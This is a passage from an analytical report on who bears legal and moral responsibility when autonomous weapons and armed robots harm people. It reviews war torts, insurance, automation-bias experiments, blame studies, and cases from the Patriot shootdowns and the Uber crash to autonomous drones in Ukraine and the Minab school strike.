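In 2016 the law professor Rebecca Crootof proposed "war torts" to fill part of this gap. A tort is a civil wrong that leads to compensation rather than criminal punishment. The proposal addresses cases in which an autonomous weapon seriously violates the law of war but nobody is guilty of a war crime. The state that used the weapon would have to pay, regardless of fault, and criminal law would still deal with people who are guilty. A 2022 article extended the idea to civilian harm from lawful attacks, with or without autonomous weapons.

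This would be the simplest route for the bystander, who would have to prove that the army's robot shot them, but not who enabled level four or what that person knew. It would also give armies a financial reason to buy robots that make fewer mistakes.

One objection to strict liability is that the states with the most autonomous weapons would have to agree to it, and some of them have resisted binding rules of any kind in Geneva. Another is that a rich state might treat the payments as a fee for shooting civilians. I find this less convincing, because a state can currently shoot some civilians by mistake and pay nothing. Proof is a more practical problem, since a family in a bombed town may not know whose drone hit the house. Even strict liability therefore needs logs that identify the machine and its owner.

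### Does a named operator help the bystander?

People often assume that victims are better off when the record names whoever authorised the force. Nobody seems to have tested this by comparing payments with and without a named operator, but the rules give a fairly good idea of when it should be true:

| Who runs the robot | What A's name adds | Who would probably pay |
|---|---|---|
| Security firm | Makes it easier to prove that an employee was careless | The firm or its insurer |
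| American city police | Identifies the officer to sue, who may be immune | The city, if anyone |
| US military, at home in peacetime | Helps to show that somebody broke a specific order | The federal government, unless an exception applies |
| Any army, in war | Very little | The state, if it broke the law of war or chooses to pay |

Naming the person who authorised the force is most useful when someone richer is liable for that person's actions. McGee was driving his own car, so no employer was liable for his 67% of the blame. If a Florida jury assigned 67% to A, the security firm would normally have to pay that share as A's employer. The blame would then move from the manufacturer to the firm, and the bystander would lose out only if the firm couldn't pay.

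The firm could easily be unable to pay. It can pay compensation only from its assets and insurance, and a small guarding company may own little and lease its robot. Its insurer might refuse to pay because liability policies commonly exclude deliberate injury, and A deliberately enabled a gun. Bauer also notes that insurers introduced exclusions for generative AI in January 2026, which might affect cover for a robot that takes its plans from a language model.

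Naming an operator can also do harm. The manufacturer can blame that operator, much as Tesla blamed McGee, and the firm may be tempted to sack A and treat the matter as closed. On balance, having a named operator probably helps a bystander injured by a well-insured security firm's robot and makes little difference to most others.

Compulsory insurance would help more. Under a 2018 British law, if an insured self-driving car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer must compensate the victim first and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. A similar rule for armed robots would still require the log and A's name, but the insurer and manufacturer would argue over them after the bystander had been paid.

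## Experiments on how people approve machine decisions and assign blame

The jury in *Benavides* assigned 67% of the responsibility to the driver and 33% to the carmaker, and there was no formula to check that split against. If the guard robot's case went to court, A's lawyer might well argue that the robot had made nearly all of the decision and A had only gone along with it. Experiments can test how often people in A's position simply go along, and how outsiders divide the blame afterwards.

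### The human's share of a decision

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, put a number on the human's contribution. They use entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. A choice between two equally likely options has an entropy of one bit, and a choice you can predict with certainty has an entropy of zero. The human's responsibility is the share of the uncertainty about their choice that remains once you know what the machine recommended:

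```
responsibility = H(X|Y) / H(X)

where H(X|Y) = H(X,Y) − H(Y)
```

X is the human's choice and Y is the machine's classification. H(X) is the uncertainty about X, H(X,Y) is the uncertainty about both together, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains when you know Y.

Suppose the guard robot reports 100 people over a year and asks A each time whether to unlock level four. It labels 50 of them "intruder" and 50 "harmless". A approves unlocking it for 45 of the "intruders" and 5 of the "harmless" people.

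```
H(X)            = 1 bit     (50 yes, 50 no)
H(X|Y)          = −0.9 log2(0.9) − 0.1 log2(0.1) ≈ 0.47 bits
responsibility  ≈ 0.47 / 1 = 47%
```

A followed the robot 90% of the time and still gets nearly half the responsibility. The figure would be 14% if A had followed it 98% of the time, and zero if A had always followed it.

The measure would put A's responsibility at 100% if A ignored the robot and tossed a coin. It would be close to zero if A studied every picture carefully and the robot was almost always right, because the two would almost always agree. The measure therefore reflects how far A's choices depend on something other than the robot, which is different from how much care A took. It is also an average over many decisions, so nobody can calculate it for 02:14 alone. It fits a ten-minute authorisation badly, because A decides before the robot has classified anyone.

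Douer and Meyer tested the measure on 60 students in Tel Aviv, who played quality inspectors in a factory. Each product appeared as a rectangle, and defective products tended to be longer. A light next to it turned red or green to show a machine's classification of the product. The students won or lost points for each decision, and judged 100 products with each of two lights. Working alone, a "weak" inspector or light could classify about 69% of products correctly, and a "good" one about 87%.

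In the results below, the ideal share is the formula's value for someone who makes the best possible use of both the rectangle and the light. The actual share comes from the students' choices. The students also rated their own contribution in a questionnaire.

| Inspector | Light | Ideal share | Actual share | Felt responsibility (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Weak | Good | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
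| Good | Weak | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Good | Good | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The weak inspectors with an accurate indicator light should have followed it nearly always, but they overrated their own ability and told good products from bad ones less well than the light did alone. This problem seems to be common. Wilson and colleagues cite a review of more than a hundred experiments in which humans and AI together generally did worse than the better of the two alone. The shortfall was clearest where the AI was better than the human.

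If the robot recognises intruders much better than A does, A can contribute very little or can make the results worse, which is a problem for anyone who wants A to be truly responsible. To improve the results, A needs to know something the robot doesn't, such as when the night shift crosses the yard. The inspectors had no such knowledge because they could see only a rectangle.

A second experiment, with 30 weak inspectors, changed only how readily the good light turned red. When it turned red more readily, it caught 99.6% of the defective products but also flagged 65% of the sound ones, so about half its warnings were false. The inspectors' actual share of responsibility rose from 43% to 85%. A manufacturer could therefore raise A's measured responsibility by making the robot flag nearly everybody, though few people would call that better human control.

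The students' sense of responsibility tracked their actual share quite well, but it depended more on how good they thought the light was than on what they had contributed. An operator who has heard an exaggerated sales pitch might therefore feel less responsible than their logged choices indicate.

### Giving way to a machine

Unlike the students, who trusted a good machine too little, participants in a later set of simulated drone strikes trusted a useless one far too much. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) reminded participants that mistakes could kill children, then gave them 12 rounds of a difficult memory task. In each round, participants saw eight greyscale pictures for 650 milliseconds each, four with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian one. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant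 had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed, and the participant could change the answer before choosing whether to fire a missile.

When a robot that gave random opinions disagreed with participants, they changed their identification 58.3% of the time in a laboratory experiment with 135 people and 67.3% of the time in an online version with 423. When the robot disagreed, accuracy fell from 72% to 54% in the laboratory and from 65% to 41% online. The robot's appearance made little difference. A plain machine that showed its verdict in a text box changed people's minds 65% of the time, compared with 68% for an animated humanoid that talked and made facial expressions.

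Someone who is right 72% of the time should usually change their answer when a partner who is right 90% of the time disagrees. The online participants rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9, but they had no evidence that it was better. The robot had introduced itself as fallible, and nobody learned after a round whether they or the robot had been right. An operator who had done regular drills with the guard robot would at least know how often it makes mistakes.

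Participants also became about 16 percentage points more confident when the robot happened to agree with them, although its agreement gave them no information. If A tells an inquiry "I was 90% sure", part of that certainty may have come from the red box on the screen. More encouragingly, participants were less willing to switch from "civilian" to "enemy" than from "enemy" to "civilian".

A larger study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), found less deference. It asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from features such as tail shape. After five practice rounds, each person did ten rounds with a time limit. In most of them, an adviser then gave an opinion, which was right or wrong at random. The survey described the adviser as an AI or a human analyst, and as extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training.

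Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. This figure isn't directly comparable with Holbrook's much higher ones because it includes rounds in which the adviser agreed with the participant. Random advice should disagree about half the time, so participants probably changed their answer in roughly 46% of disagreements.

The study's main finding was that people with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to switch after AI advice. Their estimated chance of switching was 25%, compared with 20% for people who knew least about AI and 16% for those with the most background. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. If that is right, a security firm that shows A a one-hour video about AI could make A more trusting of it. But the researchers didn't assign anybody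 to learn about AI, so people with more background may have differed in other ways. Switching also wasn't always a mistake, because half of the advice was correct.

### Soldiers and cadets

Members of the public are a poor substitute for trained operators, and more recent studies have used military samples. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country survey who were also 25 or younger and had been to university.

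In the easier rounds, where a careful person could check the answer against the guide, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer less than half as often as the public. They did so in 3.9% of all trials with AI advice, compared with 9.0% for the public. The advice was correct in half of those trials. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the public, based on a statistical model that adjusts for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

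The cadets also switched almost twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing (8.5% against 4.6%), while the matched public hardly distinguished between them. This fits Lushenko's (2024) finding in *Trust but verify* that American service members' trust in AI partners depends on technical specifications, perceived effectiveness and oversight. These results suggest that showing an accurate error rate for the guard robot on the console might influence a trained operator.

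Military training may explain the gap, but the study can't confirm it. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after many people had learned from using chatbots that AI can give wrong answers in a confident tone. The cadets were also volunteers from one course, and none was operating a weapon.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that training doesn't cure excessive distrust. That figure looks misleading because it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with an answer that was already right, and keeping that answer isn't rejecting the advice. The analysis covers 1,592 trials from the public, which is roughly the number you would get by counting every easier round with AI advice (702 people × 5 rounds × 4/9 = 1,560).

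*AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the abstract of a study that built a replica of a real AI targeting aid and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments. The personnel tended to resist the system's recommendations, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage, contrary to the usual fear that people defer too readily to machines. Explanations of the system's reasoning reduced this resistance and made the personnel assess the recommendations more thoughtfully.

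Whether such resistance is a bias depends on what information the machine has. An officer who refuses a recommended strike because too many civilians are nearby may be applying the law correctly. But distrust can also lead to civilian deaths. According to Kahn and colleagues, for example, the Aegis system on the *Vincennes* correctly identified the Iranian aircraft as a civilian airliner before the crew overrode the system.

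These results conflict less than they seem to, because Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory to compare with the robot's assessment, whereas the cadets had a picture and a guide in front of them. People apparently defer to the machine most when they cannot check its assessment. If A is looking at a blurred heat image at 02:14, A is in a position closer to that of Holbrook's participants, even if A trained at West Point.

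Machines can influence judgements of value as well as fact. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 American military cadets work for three months with either a robot or a human assistant. The cadets then faced an imaginary war in which they could spare civilians by accepting more deaths overall. Their options ranged from the deaths of all six million soldiers and no civilians to the deaths of all four million civilians and no soldiers.

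The assistant first recommended minimising total deaths, and 30 of the 62 cadets changed their answer. The robot assistant was about as persuasive as the human one (20 of 41 cadets against 10 of 21). Each cadet's assistant then recommended protecting civilians, and 28 of the 30 cadets who had changed their answer changed it again. About two-thirds of all the cadets ended with their original answer, and nearly all the rest ended with one more protective of civilians.

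This choice is closer to writing the guard robot's standing rule than to unlocking level four. The study had no group that answered three times without advice, so some cadets may have changed their minds without being influenced by it. All of them also heard the two recommendations in the same order. When the cadets explained their answers, hardly any said that they were just following the assistant, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer". If an investigator asked the security manager about the rule, the manager would probably also talk about intruders and risks, even if the manager had adopted it because software suggested it.

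### Training, time, a second approver and accountability

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) discusses the EU AI Act's explicit mention of automation bias. Providers can try to reduce this bias in several ways, but the evidence for them is uneven.

In laboratory classification tasks, people who have read a warning that an AI can be wrong copy fewer of its errors, but they may still make more errors than people who work without AI. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews the wider research and, as Kahn and colleagues summarise it, finds that the most effective designs make people engage critically with the output and verify it independently. Explanations are riskier, because simplistic or very demanding ones can increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI. The Israeli personnel benefited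 from explanations, but they already tended to distrust the system.

Giving A more time may not be enough. Holbrook's participants could look at the final picture for as long as they liked, and most of them still deferred to the machine. Horowitz and Kahn's participants had ten seconds in the easier rounds and seven in the harder ones, where they switched their answers about three percentage points more often. But the harder pictures also hid more of the aircraft, so the difference could be due to the shorter time, the worse view, or both.

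Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see the machine's recommendation, or showing it only on request. Similar measures reduced overtrust in an experiment on planning healthy meals. Their own results give some reason to doubt that this would work, since their participants had to commit to an answer before they heard from the robot and then abandoned it anyway. Requiring A to enter "colleague" or "intruder" before the red box appeared would still improve the guard robot's log, because investigators could see whether the robot had changed A's mind.

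As early as 2000, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and their colleagues directly tested the effects of a second person and of accountability in two studies of people doing simulated flight tasks with an automated aid. *Automation bias and errors* compared two-person crews with people working alone. The crews were just as likely to miss a problem that the aid had missed, and just as likely to follow a wrong instruction from the aid when other instruments contradicted it. Training about automation bias made people less likely to follow wrong instructions but no less likely to miss problems.

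That weakens the case for the two-key arrangement if B sits next to A and watches the same screen. B would probably be more useful looking at a camera feed without the robot's labels and answering before hearing A's opinion. The crews in the study worked together, so two independent approvers might still do better.

The other study, *Accountability and automation bias*, is more encouraging. Participants who knew they would be accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation errors. This is perhaps the best experimental argument for having a named operator, since it suggests naming one could prevent some injuries as well as help investigators afterwards.

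The argument is weakened by a difference in timing. Participants in a laboratory expect to answer for their decisions within the hour, but A could work for years without anyone reading the log, because firms tend to read logs only after an accident. If a supervisor went through a few of A's ordinary decisions with A every month, A's situation would be closer to what the experiment tested. The supervisor would have to question refusals as well as approvals, or A might learn that the safest course is never to unlock anything.

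### Whom outsiders blame

After someone is hurt, other people judge A, usually from a short description of the event. Researchers imitate this with vignettes, brief stories that differ in one or two details. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), by Edmond Awad, Sydney Levine and colleagues, is the best-known study of shared control. It described cars that killed a pedestrian while controlled by a main driver and a second driver who could step in. Either driver could be a human or a machine.

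When a human and a machine shared control and only one made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether it was the human or the machine. When both made mistakes, they blamed the machine less than the human. The shooting in the yard would often fit the second pattern, because the robot picks the wrong target and A fails to stop it. A would then have reason to worry about becoming what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, at least in newspaper coverage.

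The *Benavides* verdict is consistent with this, since the jury assigned the inattentive driver twice the carmaker's share of the blame. But the jury also awarded punitive damages against Tesla, so it can hardly have thought the company's part was minor. Awad and colleagues worried that juries would be too lenient on faulty machines, and suggested that national safety rules might therefore be needed. One large verdict against a carmaker doesn't refute this concern, but it shows that a jury that hears the evidence in detail can blame both sides heavily.

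Experiments with military scenarios add a chain of command. In *AI in the Sky* (2019), Bertram Malle, Stuti Thapa Magar and Matthias Scheutz described a strike on a terrorist compound that risked killing a child. A human drone pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI either launched the missile or called off the strike. Among participants who were willing to judge the machines, more than 80% thought that the agent should launch, whether it was a human or a machine. But they distributed blame differently for humans and machines, apparently because they were readier to see the pilot as part of a military structure that can justify the agent's actions.

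This suggests that B's signature could protect A from public blame, since A can say that a superior approved. It would protect the robot or its manufacturer less. This is an extrapolation, because the study didn't compare approved and unapproved operators in a yard like this.

Ordinary people seem ready to blame a machine, although Sparrow argued that nobody can sensibly punish one. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (2024) turned Sparrow's own example into a vignette for 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany. General Smith sends an aircraft to attack a metal factory, but its pilot bombs a column of surrendering soldiers instead. The pilot was an experienced human called Woods in half the versions and an AI called EMEX2, fully capable of making its own decisions, in the other half. Participants were quite willing to hold the AI morally responsible, and they partly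 excused the humans who worked with it.

The apparent contradiction with the car study may come from how much the human could do. Awad's human drivers could have intervened, whereas General Smith was nowhere near the aircraft and made no obvious mistake. People would probably sympathise more with A if the robot fired half a second after picking a target than if it displayed the target for five seconds before firing.

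Blame may also depend on what the operator physically did. In earlier research that Tossell and colleagues review, people blamed humans more for harmful actions and robots more for harmful failures to act, although the difference shrank when the robot looked or behaved more like a person. Kahn and colleagues also note that people generally judge harmful inaction less severely than harmful action, even when the result is the same. Observers might therefore judge an operator who pressed "yes" to a shot more harshly than one who watched the countdown and didn't press "no", even if the bystander's injury was identical and the second operator was more careless.

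People can also condemn a machine even if they see little moral agency in it. *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas* (2025) found that participants generally attributed more moral agency to human drivers than to AI. It suggests that this lack of agency could make them condemn the AI more strongly, because they think it can only do what someone has programmed it to do. That reasoning also gives them grounds to blame the programmer or the manufacturer, which a study that asks only about the driver and the car would not measure.

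Public blame is a poor guide to who pays, because payment depends on rules such as employers' liability and immunity. Vignettes also state facts that an inquiry would have to establish, such as that the pilot knew the soldiers had surrendered or that the driver had time to brake. A, B and the manufacturer would spend months disputing such facts.

An experiment could resemble the guard robot's case more closely by giving mock jurors the audit log itself. Half of them would see a log with only A's and B's names. The rest would see the same log with two more entries that name the manager who wrote the standing rule and the person who gave A twelve robots to watch. If the extra names shifted much of the blame away from A, the log designer's choice of whom to name would have influenced the verdict.

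## Cases in which investigators looked for the person responsible

Unlike the mock jurors, who would have a log to read, real investigators often start with wreckage and with witnesses who work for the organisation under suspicion. Nobody seems to have published an inquiry into a shooting quite like the one in the yard, but several real deaths resemble it in some respect. They involve a missile battery, a bomb-disposal robot, a test car, two groups of drones and a targeting database.

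### Patriot missiles and allied aircraft

Patriot is an American air-defence system. Its computer tracks objects by radar, classifies them and can launch missiles at them, while a small crew supervises. In 2003, early in the Iraq war, Patriots shot down two allied aircraft in less than two weeks, killing all three people on board.

The first was a British Tornado returning to Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of an RAF board of inquiry. As the Tornado began its descent, its flight path matched the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the battery crew's screen showed one coming straight at them. The battery sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide,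 and they fired. The board found that they had followed their rules of engagement, which allowed them to fire in self-defence.

The board had good evidence. It examined the Tornado's data recorder and the wreckage, read statements from British and American witnesses, and shared information with the US Army, which was running its own investigations. It found eight contributory factors, including these:

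- The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just the ones Iraq was likely to have.
- The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that gave the aircrew no warning.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery.
- The battery had not loaded one of the two sets of identification codes that might have shown that the Tornado was friendly.
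- The people who planned the aircraft's route home had not allowed for the position of the Patriots.

The crew made the decision to fire. The summary describes the battery as operating "autonomously", meaning that the crew were working without a direct link to headquarters. They could have prevented the deaths by waiting, because the Tornado's path was about to change and the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft. But the army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

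Ivor Caplin, a junior defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame, which he called typical of aircraft accidents (Caplin 2004). The summary doesn't name the soldier who fired, the officer in charge or whoever chose the computer's criteria. The Ministry of Defence's *Operations in Iraq* names the two dead airmen, Kevin Main and David Williams. It's hard to object much to leaving the crew unnamed, since they had a minute to decide and poor information about what was in the sky. But people also caused most of the other factors, and they had much longer to make their decisions.

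Press accounts were more critical of the crew. The Register (2004) quoted a description of them as "inexperienced". The ministry's summary describes them as fully trained, but in generic threats rather than Iraqi ones or false alarms, which moves the blame from the soldiers to whoever designed their course.

On 2 April, two Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 that was returning to its aircraft carrier and killed the pilot, Nathan White. Paul Scharre describes the shooting in *Army of None* (2018). A false missile track appeared on the screens, and an officer ordered the battery to bring its launchers to "ready". The system was in automatic firing mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready, although nobody had given an order to shoot. This is the closest real parallel to A's ten minutes at level four, except that A knew the command allowed the robot to fire, while the officer may have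 thought of the order as preparation.

In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that its operators had learned to trust the software. It recommended giving them more control. It also pointed out that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties, while the Patriots had faced only nine ballistic missiles. With numbers like these, even a very accurate system produces many false alarms. Suppose that Patriot had caught all nine missiles and mistaken one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile:

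```
false alarms            41,000 / 10,000   ≈ 4.1
real missiles                               9
share of false alarms   4.1 / (4.1 + 9)   ≈ 31%
```

The operators in the control cabin when the missiles launched had been told to "trust the system" by people who were not there. This was poor advice for a war in which nearly everything in the sky was friendly, as the example shows, although its error rate is invented.

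The US military has published much less about the second shooting than the British did about the first. No court martial or public reprimand appears to have followed either.

### The police chief in Dallas

On 7 July 2016, Micah Johnson shot and killed five police officers in Dallas and then retreated into a college building. After negotiations failed, police attached about a pound of plastic explosive to a bomb-disposal robot early the next morning, steered it towards Johnson and detonated the charge, which killed him. The robot was not autonomous, so the police made every decision about its use.

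David Brown, the police chief, left little doubt that he had approved the plan. Within hours he said that police had seen no other option. A few days later he said that his officers had come up with the idea in 15 or 20 minutes, and that he had asked how much explosive they would use and told them not to bring the building down. He added that he would do it again. The officers who devised the plan, drove the robot and set off the charge received far less attention.

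Chief Brown gave this approval verbally, and the public evidence for it is mostly his own account. That was enough because he wanted people to know that the decision was his. A chief who expected to be sued might have described the conversation differently, and San Francisco's short-lived policy had the same weakness.

A grand jury, a group of citizens who decide whether the evidence justifies a criminal trial, declined to indict any of the officers in January 2018. Texas grand juries meet in secret and don't give reasons, so outsiders can't tell whether the jurors considered Brown's approval separately from the acts of the officers who carried it out. They may not have needed to, because if the force was justified, neither approving it nor applying it was a crime. Texas law lets police use deadly force to protect other people, and Johnson had just killed five people and was still threatening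 to kill more.

The decision did not obviously harm Brown's career either. He retired from the Dallas force in October 2016, a few months after the shooting, and became head of Chicago's police in 2020.

Responsibility is easier to trace in the Dallas case than in the others, but the case is the least useful for understanding autonomous machines. The robot did not choose its target, so investigators never had to consider whether it had picked the wrong man.

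### A test car in Arizona

On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a dark road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own software. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, had switched on the automated mode about 20 minutes earlier. Her job was to watch the road and take over if necessary.

The case isn't about a weapon, but it has the best public record of any in this section. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the last few seconds from the car's data:

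| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The radar detected Herzberg, and the software labelled her a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The label changed repeatedly between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" |
| 1.2 | The software recognised the danger and began a one-second pause |
| 0.2 | The pause ended, an alarm sounded and the car began to slow down |
| 0.02 | Vasquez took hold of the steering wheel |

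Uber's engineers had made several of the relevant decisions. Each time the software relabelled Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't work out where she was going. It also wasn't designed to expect pedestrians outside crossings. The one-second pause was meant to stop the car from braking for false alarms, and the engineers assumed the safety driver would deal with real ones. Uber had also disabled Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's software was driving.

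Video from inside the car showed Vasquez looking down, with her eyes off the road for about a third of the trip, including most of the last few seconds. Police obtained records from the streaming service Hulu, which showed that a talent show had been playing on her phone. Her lawyers said that she was only listening to it and was reading work messages on another phone. Hulu's records couldn't show whether she was watching, just as a log of the guard robot's enabling switch can't show whether A was looking at the screen.

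The NTSB's main finding was that Vasquez failed to monitor the car because her phone distracted her. The NTSB also blamed Uber for assessing risks and supervising safety drivers poorly, and for failing to guard against the complacency that sets in when a machine usually gets things right. Two details would interest anyone who employs A. Uber had originally put two people in each car but cut this to one a few months before the crash. The company could also have reviewed videos of its drivers at work but rarely did.

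In March 2019 a county attorney announced that there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable, but did not explain the reasoning in detail. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash.

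The case only partly fits Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone, though people sometimes cite it as a perfect example. Vasquez had real control, since police concluded that an attentive driver could have stopped in time, and she probably deserved some of the blame. But it is troubling that five years of proceedings ended with only her convicted, when the official investigation had also found serious faults in how her employer designed her job. This may be partly because a video of a woman looking at her lap is easy to explain to a grand jury, while it would be much harder to identify one manager who was criminally careless about staffing.

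### Ten drones near Bakhmut

Around 2024, ten autonomous drones flew into a field near Bakhmut in eastern Ukraine and killed at least two combatants, reportedly Russian soldiers. According to Castellanos-Jankiewicz, these were probably the first people killed by autonomous drones. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, said AI had identified the targets. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," he said of the area the user chooses.

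Whoever launched the drones gave a high-force authorisation for an area. Their identity, the limits they set and whether the drones kept any record are not public. There is also no sign of an inquiry. Enemy soldiers are lawful targets, so from Ukraine's point of view nothing had gone wrong. The public account depends heavily on a man who makes drones and has an interest in people believing that they work.

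The word "everything" in the quotation is worrying. If a farmer had been in the field, the drones might have killed the farmer too, and the person who launched them would be in much the same position as A. An investigator would then need a record that nobody had any reason to make at the time. A rule that requires logs only after a suspected violation is therefore not much use, and logs have to be kept for successful attacks as well.

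### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya drone exploded at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians: a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, lists the reasons Ukrainian experts think the drone was flying without an operator.

The drones that Ukraine recovered had cameras but no communication antennas. The one that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. Investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers in the wreckage, which cost a few hundred dollars each. Nvidia doesn't sell them in Russia, but *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) notes that they are available through resale markets. The computer was not encrypted, so experts could view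 the terrain images it used to navigate. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that they could also read the object-recognition code, which Ukrainian officials said showed what kinds of target the drone had been trained to attack.

The experts believe that a person programs the drone to fly to a particular place, such as a petrol station, where it picks out a target, such as a propane tank.

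This evidence comes from one side in a war. Ukrainian officials showed reporters two other drones that had failed to explode, and the reporters photographed the Nvidia module in each, but the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. Still, it is hard to see how a drone with no antenna and no radio signal could have had an operator in the usual sense, so the claim that nobody was steering it at the end seems strong.

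It is less clear that the drone's choice of target caused the deaths. In Castellanos-Jankiewicz's account, the drone failed to clear a building and exploded near people who were sheltering. If that is right, the three people may have died because the drone flew badly, not because its software selected them or the wrong tank as a target.

The published accounts do not name an operator, a commander or a unit, and no prosecution appears to have followed. The terrain pictures might show the planned route, which could help investigators estimate where the drone took off. To find out who loaded the pictures, they would probably need a Russian record, a captured soldier or an intercepted conversation. A signed command like the one in the guard robot's log would identify that person, but no army would want to put its officers' names in a weapon that the enemy could recover. The army could keep the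 signed command at the launch site instead, but then the enemy's investigators couldn't read it.

*Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (The Insider, 2026) reports that, according to the people who examined the wreckage, operators had directed the drone towards a specific target. The human decision may therefore have been more precise than Castellanos-Jankiewicz suggests in saying that the operators chose only a category of target. If somebody chose a petrol station in a city as the destination, a prosecutor could examine that choice in the ordinary way. Whoever made it might still escape liability under the legal tests for intent, but the drone's behaviour in its last few seconds would be only part of the case. The main obstacle for now is that nobody knows whom to charge.

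### The school in Minab

A Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the Iranian city of Minab on 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran. The missile was not a robot in the sense used in this report, and the dispute concerns how the school became a target. Many people probably know who approved the strike, but they work for the US military.

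The death toll is uncertain. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts it at 156 civilians, including 120 children, while Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 adults.

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, software that combines intelligence and helps officers find and manage targets. That is an average of about one every 86 seconds, although many people worked in parallel and planners had presumably prepared some targets long before. Steven Feldstein, a former American official whom O'Connor interviewed, said that operators have very little time to check whether such targets are really military.

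Accounts differ on how much the software contributed to the mistake. O'Connor cites press reports that blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. But officials told The New York Times (2026) in March that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and the mistake was probably an ordinary human error. They said that Claude, Anthropic's language model, worked with Maven to identify points of interest but did not directly create targets.

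Both accounts could be partly true. The site had apparently been listed in a database as a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and an outdated entry can lead people to bomb the wrong building even without sophisticated software. But software that produces targets faster than people can check them makes them more likely to miss an outdated entry.

The most specific allegation about people comes from Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, a CNN report from July. According to its anonymous sources, databases displayed warnings that the intelligence on some targets was badly out of date, and senior commanders bypassed the warnings and approved the strikes. Two of the sources said the commanders did this for "expediency". If this is accurate, the warnings served roughly the purpose of Article 14 of the EU AI Act, because they showed people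 when not to rely on the system. The responsible decision would then be easy to locate, because somebody had to dismiss the warning. There is no public information on whether the database recorded who dismissed it.

It would also be a decision by people in B's position or well above it. The sailors or soldiers who launched the missile presumably received coordinates and had no way to see a school.

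The investigation has moved slowly:

- **Early March.** The first two stages of a standard damage assessment indicated within a week that the United States was responsible. Turse (2026), in *Pentagon Report*, described the preliminary finding as a "targeting error".
- **April.** A general from outside Central Command, the headquarters running the war, submitted the findings of a separate investigation. The Pentagon has not named this general.
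- **May.** The head of Central Command said that the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026).
- **July.** Central Command still had the report. Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, covered the demands in Congress to see it.
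- **26 November.** The Pentagon had still not released its findings, as O'Connor reported that day.

Cohen's sources also complained that nobody had ordered the third stage of the damage assessment, in which analysts review all the relevant intelligence. An American official replied that the general's investigation was meant to replace it, and that the delay came from having to examine failures that went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. That is plausible, but it is also a convenient reason for withholding a report that has been ready since spring. President Trump said he didn't think a conclusive report was possible.

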